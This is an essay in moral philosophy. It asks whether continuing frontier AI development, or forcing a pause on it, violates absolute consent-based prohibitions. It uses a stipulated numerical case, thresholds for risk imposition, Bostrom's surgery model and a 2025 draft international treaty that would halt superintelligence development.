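# When Pausing and Continuing Frontier AI Both Break Consent-Based Prohibitions

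## The choice and the two prohibitions

Frontier AI means the most capable current AI models. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some leaders of those companies, and many outside researchers, think a coming generation of models could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. Nobody has asked the people who would die whether they accept that risk. A government could lower it by ordering the work to stop, but the order would bind developers who never agreed to stop, and a worldwide halt would have to bind whole nations without their agreement too.

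Most of the public argument over this choice is about how likely the catastrophe is, how large the benefits would be, and how much time a halt would gain. Some moral views contain absolute consent-based prohibitions, which are rules against treating people in a certain way unless they have agreed to it, no matter how much good it would do. One such view, the no-imposed-risk view, forbids exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent. Another, the no-coercion view, forbids forcing people or nations to stop an activity when they have not consented to the restriction. Someone who finds both views plausible may be unable to name any course of action that both would allow.

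### The options in late 2026

Continuing means that governments let frontier development go on at the pace developers choose. In a coercive pause, a government uses law or threats to stop frontier development by developers or nations that have not agreed to stop. An agreed pause binds only those who have accepted it.

Continuing is the default. In September 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and described the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He can also veto any law Congress passes. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November midterms. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

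The calls for something else range from a request for the means to slow AI development to a demand for prison terms. The mildest is the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They explain that every company and every country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone (letter reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They want the ability to slow down but do not ask anyone to use it yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed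 out.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in two essays. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slowing progress without halting model training, with outside evaluators inside the companies and coordination among governments. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and admit evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible.

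Amodei's scheme falls short of a pause but still involves some coercion. A company that wanted to use its new model immediately to develop the next one would have to wait, whether or not it had agreed to the rule. A strict opponent of coercion would therefore object to a short compulsory stop for the same reason as a long one. Those who fear extinction most object that the scheme does too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard for an international deal.

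Two legislative proposals come much closer to a coercive pause. In the United States, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office on 3 September 2026, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence as either a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The second definition sets a lower bar than the word "superintelligence"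 suggests. The senator's office described the legislation as forthcoming, and in mid-September WLRN still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. By the end of November, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Sanders and Casar had introduced it in September.

The British counterpart began with ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would be a crime to develop one intentionally or to recklessly disregard the risk of developing one. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever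 is greater. The same penalties would apply to work on AI systems that carry out AI research with material autonomy, which frontier developers have already begun.

Two of the draft's provisions closely parallel the moral views at issue. The recklessness offence punishes people for creating a danger, even if no one is harmed. And developers who deliberately work towards superintelligence cannot argue in defence that they intended the work to produce "benefits of any kind", which is about as close to an absolute prohibition as a statute comes. But the draft would enforce the rule with prison, including for developers who never accepted it.

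The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by ControlAI's founder, Miotti. It is unlikely to pass. Private member's bills like this one very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* noted, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers will not support it, though they are looking at narrower measures.

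An agreed pause would avoid the problem of force. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, recalls that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt saw no sign that the companies could or would pause on their own. While that remains true, a government today must choose between Continuing and a pause that involves some compulsion.

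### Consent, risk and coercion

A person consents to a particular kind of treatment when they agree to it, know roughly what it involves, and are free to refuse. A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing what could go wrong has consented to that operation and its risks, but not to a second operation that the surgeon decides on while she is under anesthesia.

Public support is a weaker condition than consent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* quotes an October 2025 open letter whose more than 50,000 signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Hundreds of millions of people could still object despite such buy-in. A strict consent-based prohibition requires the consent of each person affected, so a majority cannot waive it for the rest.

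Risk imposition is exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows why the definition includes risks that never cause harm. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If she prescribes B and he recovers, she has still done something wrong, because she gambled with his life when a safe alternative was available. By the same reasoning, people exposed to risk by frontier AI development could still have a complaint even if it turned out well.

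Ordinary life still involves imposing risks on other people. A friend who accepts a lift to the airport has agreed to the small chance of a crash, but the driver also exposes pedestrians to a chance of death without their agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to argue that even someone with an absolute rule against killing the innocent cannot plausibly forbid every act that might kill an innocent person, since nearly any act might. The usual solution is a risk threshold, a probability of harm above which imposing the risk counts as a violation. The encyclopedia uses 0.1% as an illustration. The word "serious" in the no-imposed-risk view stands for some such number, and what the view forbids depends heavily on which number is chosen.

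An absolute prohibition holds however much good breaking it would do. Suppose a medical researcher could find a cure by experimenting on one patient without her knowledge. A colleague who held a weighty rule against this might give way if the cure would save a thousand people, but one who held an absolute rule would refuse even if it would save a million. Philosophers including Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe thought that some moral rules are absolute.

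Coercion is making people do something, or stop doing it, by force or by the threat of a penalty. A neighbour who talks a student into turning her music down has persuaded her, whereas a police officer who gets her to do it by threatening to take her speakers has coerced her. The no-coercion view allows a restriction to be enforced if the person accepted it, so a tennis club can suspend a member under rules she signed on joining. Speed limits are harder to justify because most motorists never signed anything, and anyone who holds the no-coercion view has to explain why traffic law is acceptable.

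### Three ways for both options to look wrong

Two options can both be wrong in logically different ways, and a remedy that works for one may be useless for another. The example of a doctor whose patient has a deadly infection can illustrate all of them.

Suppose the doctor has two absolute rules: never reveal what a patient has confided, and never leave someone in mortal danger without a warning. The patient refuses to let her tell his wife, so she breaks one rule by speaking and the other by staying silent. This is a prohibition dilemma, a situation in which a moral theory forbids every available option. A theory that contains both the ban on imposed risk and the ban on coercion produces the same dilemma for AI, because continuing breaks the first ban and a coercive pause breaks the second. More facts about the wife's chances or the extinction risk will not help much unless they show that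 one of the rules does not apply.

Suppose instead that the doctor has only one rule, against exposing people to a deadly infection without their consent. Sending the patient home would expose his family, and keeping him on the ward would expose the other patients, though with a lower chance of infection. The rule forbids both options, even though confidentiality isn't involved. A pause can create the same problem because it leaves some extinction risk. Somebody may evade it, or development may resume before anyone knows how to make the systems safe. If the remaining risk is above the threshold, the no-imposed-risk view forbids both pausing and Continuing, even if every developer has agreed to stop. In these cases the two violations are of the same kind and differ in size, so it is clear what choosing the smaller one would mean. It is not obvious which violation is smaller when the choice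 is between breaking a confidence and leaving someone in danger, or between a 5% risk and a prison sentence.

Finally, suppose the doctor has no settled rule. She finds two codes of ethics fairly convincing, and about equally so. One forbids ever breaking a confidence and has no rule about warnings. The other requires the warning and does not treat confidentiality as absolute. Each code leaves her a permitted option, but she does not know which code is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty and describe it with credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1 that a claim or moral view is right. Someone torn between the no-imposed-risk view and the no-coercion view, and unwilling to accept both at once, is in the same position. Neither view need contain a dilemma, so a good argument against one of them would help this person, but showing that a sound moral theory can never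 forbid everything would not.

### The worked case

A single case with fixed numbers makes it possible to compare these structures, and to test proposed ways of choosing against the same facts. Its figures are stipulations. They keep the arithmetic simple and forecast nothing. (For comparison, Common Dreams cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.)

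A decision-maker, such as the head of a government with the power to enforce a halt, must choose between Continuing and a coercive pause, the only two options. The world has 8 billion people.

| | Continuing | Coercive pause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 400 million | 80 million |
| People certainly coerced | 0 | 100,000 |

The expected deaths are the risk multiplied by the population. This average is never the actual death toll, because under Continuing there is a 95% chance that AI kills nobody and a 5% chance that it kills everybody. Each person's own risk of being killed is therefore also 5%. Road traffic is different, because it can be nearly certain that somebody will die while each pedestrian's risk stays tiny.

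Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build the systems. That is a fair point about the real world, where the figure for Continuing would change with developers' conduct. In the case, however, the 5% already includes the effect of whatever precautions developers would choose to take.

The decision-maker has a credence of 0.40 in the no-imposed-risk view, 0.35 in the no-coercion view and 0.25 in the welfare view, which has no absolute prohibitions and ranks options by expected benefit and harm to people. These credences add up to 1, leaving none for a theory that contains both prohibitions, so the case is one of moral uncertainty. It would become a conflict within one theory if the options stayed the same but the decision-maker were certain of a theory with both prohibitions. That theory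 would forbid Continuing because of its 5% risk, provided that the theory's risk threshold is below 5%, and would forbid the pause because it coerces 100,000 people.

The verdicts depend on the risk threshold, which the case does not specify. Only the no-imposed-risk view's verdict changes across the rows below, because the no-coercion view forbids the pause in every row and the welfare view never absolutely forbids anything.

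| Risk threshold | The no-imposed-risk view forbids | Credence in views that forbid Continuing | Credence in views that forbid the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Both options | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| From 1% to just under 5% | Continuing | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 5% or higher | Neither option | 0 | 0.35 |

The middle row is the only one in which each prohibition rules out one option. In the top row, a stricter attitude to extinction risk makes the pause look worse, because the no-imposed-risk view now forbids it along with the no-coercion view. The decision-maker is then 75% confident that the pause, the safer option, is absolutely forbidden, but only 40% confident that Continuing is. Anyone who simply minimised the chance of breaking an absolute prohibition would therefore choose Continuing, which has five times the extinction risk.

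The pause prevents 320 million expected deaths, or 3,200 for every person coerced, and on those figures alone the welfare view strongly favours it. But the pause also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a great many people would die if those cures were delayed long enough. The case includes no estimate of the lost benefits. Counting only people now alive, the welfare view favours the pause as long as the delay and the coercion together do less harm than 320 million deaths.

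The case also depends on a version of the no-imposed-risk view under which a government that could stop the exposure, but lets it continue, has itself exposed people to the risk. Rules such as the one against killing usually govern what a person does herself, and give her no equally strong reason to prevent other people from doing the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these rules agent-centred constraints. If the ban on imposing risk is a rule of this type, a government that leaves developers alone may not break it, because the developers are the ones imposing the risk.

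## Why continuing can count as a forbidden imposition of risk

The charge that Continuing breaks the ban on imposed risk rests on three premises, whether the accused are the developers or a government that leaves them alone:

1. It is always wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, however much good it would do.
2. Frontier AI development exposes everyone to a serious risk of death.
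3. Most people have not consented to that risk.

Anyone who accepts all three has to conclude that Continuing is wrong, no matter how many diseases AI would cure.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts with an example in which you are in the back seat of a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and almost anyone would say no.

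Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. A new AI model may do far more good than saving five minutes. But eight billion lives are at stake, not just four lives, nobody can calculate the odds, and Altman has asked few people or none for permission, whereas the driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty to hold back.

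The no-imposed-risk view goes further than the taxi case. If 1% counts as a serious risk, the view would require the driver to get his passengers' permission even if he were carrying medicine that would save twenty people.

People have taken risks with the whole world before. In July 1945 the scientists of the Manhattan Project set off the first nuclear explosion without having completely ruled out that it would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists who studied the question reported that ignition was very unlikely but, as Häggström notes, ended their report by describing further work as "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not, so on the evidence they had, they exposed everyone to some risk of death. Whether that risk was serious depends on how likely ignition was on that evidence.

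### How likely extinction is

Several people who work on AI put the risk well above the taxi driver's 1%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, estimates a chance of about 50% that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. He bases it on how many basic disputes about AI safety remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. According to Glavred's Russian-language news report *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he had earlier put the risk anywhere from 10% to 90% and then took the middle.

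Others give lower figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind says the risk is not zero but refuses to give a number because she considers all such estimates guesses. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports her answer alongside Amodei's estimate of about 25%, which covers extremely bad outcomes in general, not only extinction.

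These figures are individuals' judgements, not measurements. They cover different periods, and newspapers have more reason to print an alarming number than a reassuring one. An outsider may well feel unable to choose between them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes being in that position in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

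But being unsure whom to believe does not make the risk small. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that Irving's figure is right and a 90% chance of no danger at all. Her probability of extinction is then 10% of 50%, or 5%, the same as in the worked case. To get it below the 0.1% that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to illustrate a risk threshold, she would have to give Irving's figure less than one chance in 500 of being right. So with a low threshold, the second premise holds even for someone very sceptical of the estimates, though an outsider at 5% could reject it if the threshold were 10%.

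### Whether users have agreed

Choosing to use AI products does not count as consenting to the risk, because it meets none of the conditions for consent. A person who signs up for a chatbot agrees to use that chatbot. Hubinger thinks that the risk from today's models is low and that the danger comes from much more capable systems, which the user has not agreed to let anyone build.

Many users also do not know what the developers believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, even a user who follows the news gets a softened account of the risk. Users cannot refuse the risk either, because closing an account does not change their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

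An AI subscriber cannot accept the risk for her neighbours, even though her subscription helps pay for the next model and may make her partly responsible for that risk. Similarly, an airline passenger accepts the danger of flying for herself, not for the families who live under the flight path. An extinction would kill babies and people who have never touched a computer, along with the heaviest users.

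Some people knowingly accept the risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that a person would tolerate in exchange for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, because so many other things could wipe out humanity and AI might protect us from them. Häggström, who discusses the idea, declines to name his own figure but says it is well below the current risk, which he judges to be a double-digit percentage.

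A Faust parameter is the highest risk a particular person would consent to, whereas a risk threshold is the level at which a risk needs consent. Aaronson would agree to a 1% risk and refuse the 5% in the worked case, but he can only agree for himself. If everyone's consent is necessary, the person with the lowest Faust parameter decides for the whole world, and some people would surely accept no risk of extinction at all.

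### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the usual comparisons for AI development, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's "playing Russian roulette with humanity", leave out the danger of doing nothing. Bostrom compares it to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease may have a few months to live. An operation could kill her, but if it works she gains many years. He argues that humanity is in a similar state, because disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day and will kill everyone now alive within decades. Superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

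Bostrom begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once, and the probability of this is *x*. Launching raises life expectancy when

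(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. At the 5% of the worked case, launching gives an average of 1,330 years, against 40 without it.

The result does not depend on such long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also allows for the quality of life. His general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀),

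where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life became twice as good as well as 20 years longer, the cut-off would rise from 33% to 67%.

Bostrom's fuller model adds a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, which is to delay while safety research lowers the risk. People keep dying during the delay, however, so the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longer when the initial risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom would move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

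His figures also help estimate the benefits that a pause would delay, which the worked case left out. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. The pause prevents 320 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who now die in five years. If superintelligence would end almost all ordinary deaths, a pause that delayed it by much more than five years would lead to more deaths than it prevented, and the welfare view would favour Continuing.

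In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. Bostrom says this openly and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures living people's interests mainly in years of good life, though many people care about humanity's survival for its own sake. He further complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent".

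That omission matters more than the figures if one starts from the no-imposed-risk view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that the consent requirement gives a single patient a veto over some treatments, even against the will of many expert physicians. If a surgeon correctly tells a patient that an operation would give her another twenty years on average, and she still refuses, he may not operate. Like the surgeon's estimate, the 97% cut-off could show that superintelligence is a good bet for the people exposed to it, but they would still have to agree to the bet.

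Doctors presume that an unconscious patient would consent to emergency treatment only because they cannot ask her. Most of the world's adults can be asked, which weakens the analogy if Bostrom's defenders use it to justify continuing without consent. Häggström expects that the average person would find it absurd to be asked how large a risk of extinction they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this guess, but presuming consent would require guessing that people would accept the risk.

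The comparison with heart surgery has a deeper problem for both sides. A heart patient decides only for herself, but superintelligence would be like one operation performed on all eight billion people or on none. A dying woman of 80 may want it badly and a healthy man of 25 may not, so one of them would have to accept the other's choice. The no-imposed-risk view supports the man's choice, because a launch would expose him to a new danger, while a refusal would leave the woman with a disease that nobody gave her. That answer depends heavily on the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

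### A veto for everyone

Häggström condemns Continuing but does not hold the no-imposed-risk view, because he would not give every person a veto. He would ask for collective consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and he thinks that asking for everyone's consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence.

Häggström takes the problem with vetoes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In medicine, informed consent means that the patient can opt out. If everyone affected by a dam or a railway had the same power, one objector among a million neighbours could stop it, so in practice nobody could carry out a large project. With anything less than a veto, some people will have to live with a risk they refused, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call this informed consent. Häggström agrees that individual vetoes would have halted the technological progress that created much of the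 world's wealth.

Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has suggested a different test, under which a person's exposure to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, motorists endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians also ride in cars and eat food delivered by lorry. Continuing AI development might work to each person's advantage if Bostrom's figures are right, but it is harder to call it fair when a few companies choose the risk and collect most of the profit. The test also does not require consent, so someone who holds the no-imposed-risk view cannot adopt it without giving up that view.

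The difficulty about vetoes is an instance of what philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, illustrates it with a man making toast. There is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster will start a fire and kill his neighbour. If people may never impose any risk of death without consent, he needs her consent to make toast. Governments would have to prohibit every technology that pollutes slightly or sometimes has accidents. The rule also could not guide the decision-maker in the worked case, since it rules out Continuing, the pause and any other proposal.

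Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that an absolute rule can deal with uncertainty in only a few ways. Forbidding every action that might break the rule would rule out almost everything. If only actions certain to break it were forbidden, the rule would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. A developer could then go ahead with a 99% chance of killing everyone, if the benefits were large enough. The remaining option is to forbid actions whose probability of breaking the rule exceeds some threshold.

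One can also keep zero tolerance and give up absoluteness. Smith discusses the view of the philosopher David McCarthy, who holds that every imposed risk infringes somebody's rights, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. On this view, the man may make his toast. Smith replies that rights are then very weak, if a wish for toast can outweigh them. Giving up absoluteness also makes Continuing easier to defend, since the prospect of curing most diseases is a much better reason to impose a risk than wanting toast.

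### The threshold and the two skiers

The argument therefore depends mostly on where the threshold lies. Holm argues in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) that without an adequate account of this, paralysis seems to defeat the idea of a right against risk. No account is generally accepted. The figures in the literature are illustrations. Smith uses one in 500,000, the Stanford Encyclopedia uses 0.1%, and Huemer uses 10%.

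None of them falls between 1% and 5%, the only range in which the no-imposed-risk view forbids Continuing and permits the pause in the worked case. The only apparent reason to draw the line there is that it gives a convenient answer.

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raised a problem that affects any threshold. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing people who endanger others by accident. You do not know whether these skiers realise what they are doing.

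Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. The theory permits you to shoot each skier, considered separately, because 8% is below the threshold. But if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so the theory forbids you to shoot both.

A defender might say that each shot counts on its own, so shooting both skiers is permissible. But suppose you have only one bullet and can hit both skiers with it. Firing it is a single act with a 15% risk, which the threshold forbids. It would be strange if the number of bullets determined whether killing the same two people was permissible.

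Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answered by applying the threshold separately to each person's risk of having his own rights violated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains their view. Each skier has an 8% chance of being wrongly killed, which is below the 10% threshold, so you may shoot both, however many bullets you use.

This fits naturally with a consent-based prohibition, because individuals give or withhold consent to their own treatment. It also removes much of Hansson's difficulty. A railway will almost certainly kill somebody over the years, but if each neighbour's risk is minute, the company does not need permission from any of them.

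The per-person threshold also has unattractive results. Martin Smith describes a man with toxic waste to get rid of. He can tip it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or into a river with a million people downstream, each of whom would have a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these two risks, he must choose the river, even though the chance that someone is harmed is then about 63%.

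Huemer gives a worse example from war. With a threshold of 10%, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because each resident's risk of dying is only 10%. People who find that monstrous will want the total number of victims to matter, and a per-person threshold ignores it.

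### A risk that everyone shares

The per-person threshold is more lenient in these examples because the danger is spread out, as it is on the roads, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once. The table compares an ordinary technology, which causes separate accidents, with two extinction risks in a world of 8 billion people.

| | Each person's risk | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
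|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents | 1 in a million | Almost 100% | 8,000 |
| Extinction, at the same odds per person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Extinction under Continuing | 5% | 5% | 400 million |

Whether the threshold applies to each person's risk or to the chance that anyone dies matters a great deal for the separate accidents, but not for extinction, where the two figures are the same. In reality, the chance that anyone dies would be a little higher than each person's own risk, because an AI catastrophe might kill millions and spare the rest.

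Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's reply therefore helps the case against Continuing. An opponent of imposed risk who is accused of wanting to ban railways and toasters can answer that these expose each person to very little danger, while frontier AI exposes each person to a 5% chance of death. The third premise then requires a veto only over projects that seriously endanger individuals, rather than over all technology, and there have been few such projects on a global scale.

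The middle row is harder for the no-imposed-risk view. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", though he is wary of relying on calculations that multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss. Yet each person's risk falls below most thresholds, so the view gives no grounds for objecting to such a project. Anyone who still thinks the project would be wrong must have another reason.

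### When small risks add up

Huemer points out that even a per-person threshold fails when several risks fall on the same person. Frontier AI is an example, because developers release one model after another and each release exposes the same eight billion people to risk.

Häggström warns against treating Aaronson's 2% as a limit for each release. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem to be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new model from Anthropic and Google. If each release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the probability of extinction within *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This probability passes 5% at the third release, reaches 18% at the tenth, and is just over 50% after 35.

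Independence is a strong assumption. If the models are either all safe or all deadly, depending on whether one shared method of controlling them works, the total risk stays at 2% however many are released, and surviving the first release is evidence that the rest are safe. The truth is probably somewhere between full independence and full dependence. But the risk per release may grow as models become more capable, and the total could then rise faster than the formula gives.

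We must also decide whose releases to add together. Suppose ten companies each plan one release with an independent 1% risk, and the threshold is 5%. If each company counts only its own risk, all ten may go ahead, creating a combined risk of 9.6%. If each must also count the others' risks, the sixth company in the queue must stop because of the first five releases. Huemer finds the same difficulty in criminal trials. If every jury had to count the chance that other juries had convicted an innocent person, courts would have to demand more and more certainty as the number of trials grew.

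A government that chooses Continuing permits all the releases with one decision, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for their total risk. This is how the worked case gets a single figure of 5%. A developer can still say, perhaps truthfully, that the risk from its own next model is below the threshold.

Martin Smith would avoid some of these puzzles by changing what "risk" means. If a man picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, the chance of death is lower than one in 500,000. Yet this seems a clear violation of the stranger's rights, while making toast, which also carries a small risk, does not. Smith argues that a death in the shooting would need no special explanation, since the bullet had to be somewhere, whereas a death from the toaster would need one, such as faulty wiring.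 On his account, we have a right that others not act in ways where harming us would be a fairly normal result.

How this test applies to frontier AI depends on whether a catastrophe would need special explanation, which is a different dispute from the one about percentages. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. If they are right to expect this, extinction would need no special explanation, and building such a system would violate people's rights. Hubinger is less pessimistic but still says that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would take a series of unusual failures could regard it as closer to the toaster fire.

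Smith's test has a drawback, because abnormality does not add up across releases as probability does. If a disaster at any one of 35 releases would need a special explanation, a disaster somewhere in the series would need one too. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of such a disaster, his test would permit the whole series, even though it would more likely than not kill everyone. Smith points out that the two kinds of right do not contradict each other, so a person could accept his test and also keep a limit on probability, but she would then have to say what the limit is.

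## Why a coercive pause can count as forbidden

A government may not be entitled to end Continuing by force, even if Continuing exposes people to a risk they never accepted. A forced pause would deprive developers of the use of their property and the freedom to do research they believe in. Nations would have to obey rules they had rejected, and people who want more capable AI would have to go without it. The no-coercion view forbids treating people this way, whatever the pause would achieve.

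The terms of a pause determine how many people it coerces and how harshly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a full treaty that shows what a lasting worldwide halt might involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

### The 2025 draft agreement

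The treaty would limit the computation used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country could refuse. Anyone could train smaller models freely, and a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

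Member states would have 120 days to find and start monitoring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into them. Inspectors could install cameras, measure the power supply and rerun a sample of the work to check that the owner had described it honestly.

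States would also have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and could not fund, teach or publish it themselves. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do such research, and the technical body could track where they work. Each state would set its own penalties, which must be severe enough to deter. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

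Countries that stayed outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If there were credible evidence that a country was working towards superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions" against it, including sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft treats force as a last resort, requires it to be necessary and proportionate, and rules out annexing territory. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and members could still use force against it afterwards.

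| Provision | Whom it restricts | Have they agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits and permits | Developers in member states | Their governments have, but they may not have |
| Chip monitoring | Owners of large clusters, whatever they use them for | Their governments have, but they may not have |
| Research ban and interviews | AI and chip researchers | Their governments have, but they may not have |
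| Ban on chip exports | Chip makers, and buyers in non-member states | Makers may not have, and buyers have not |
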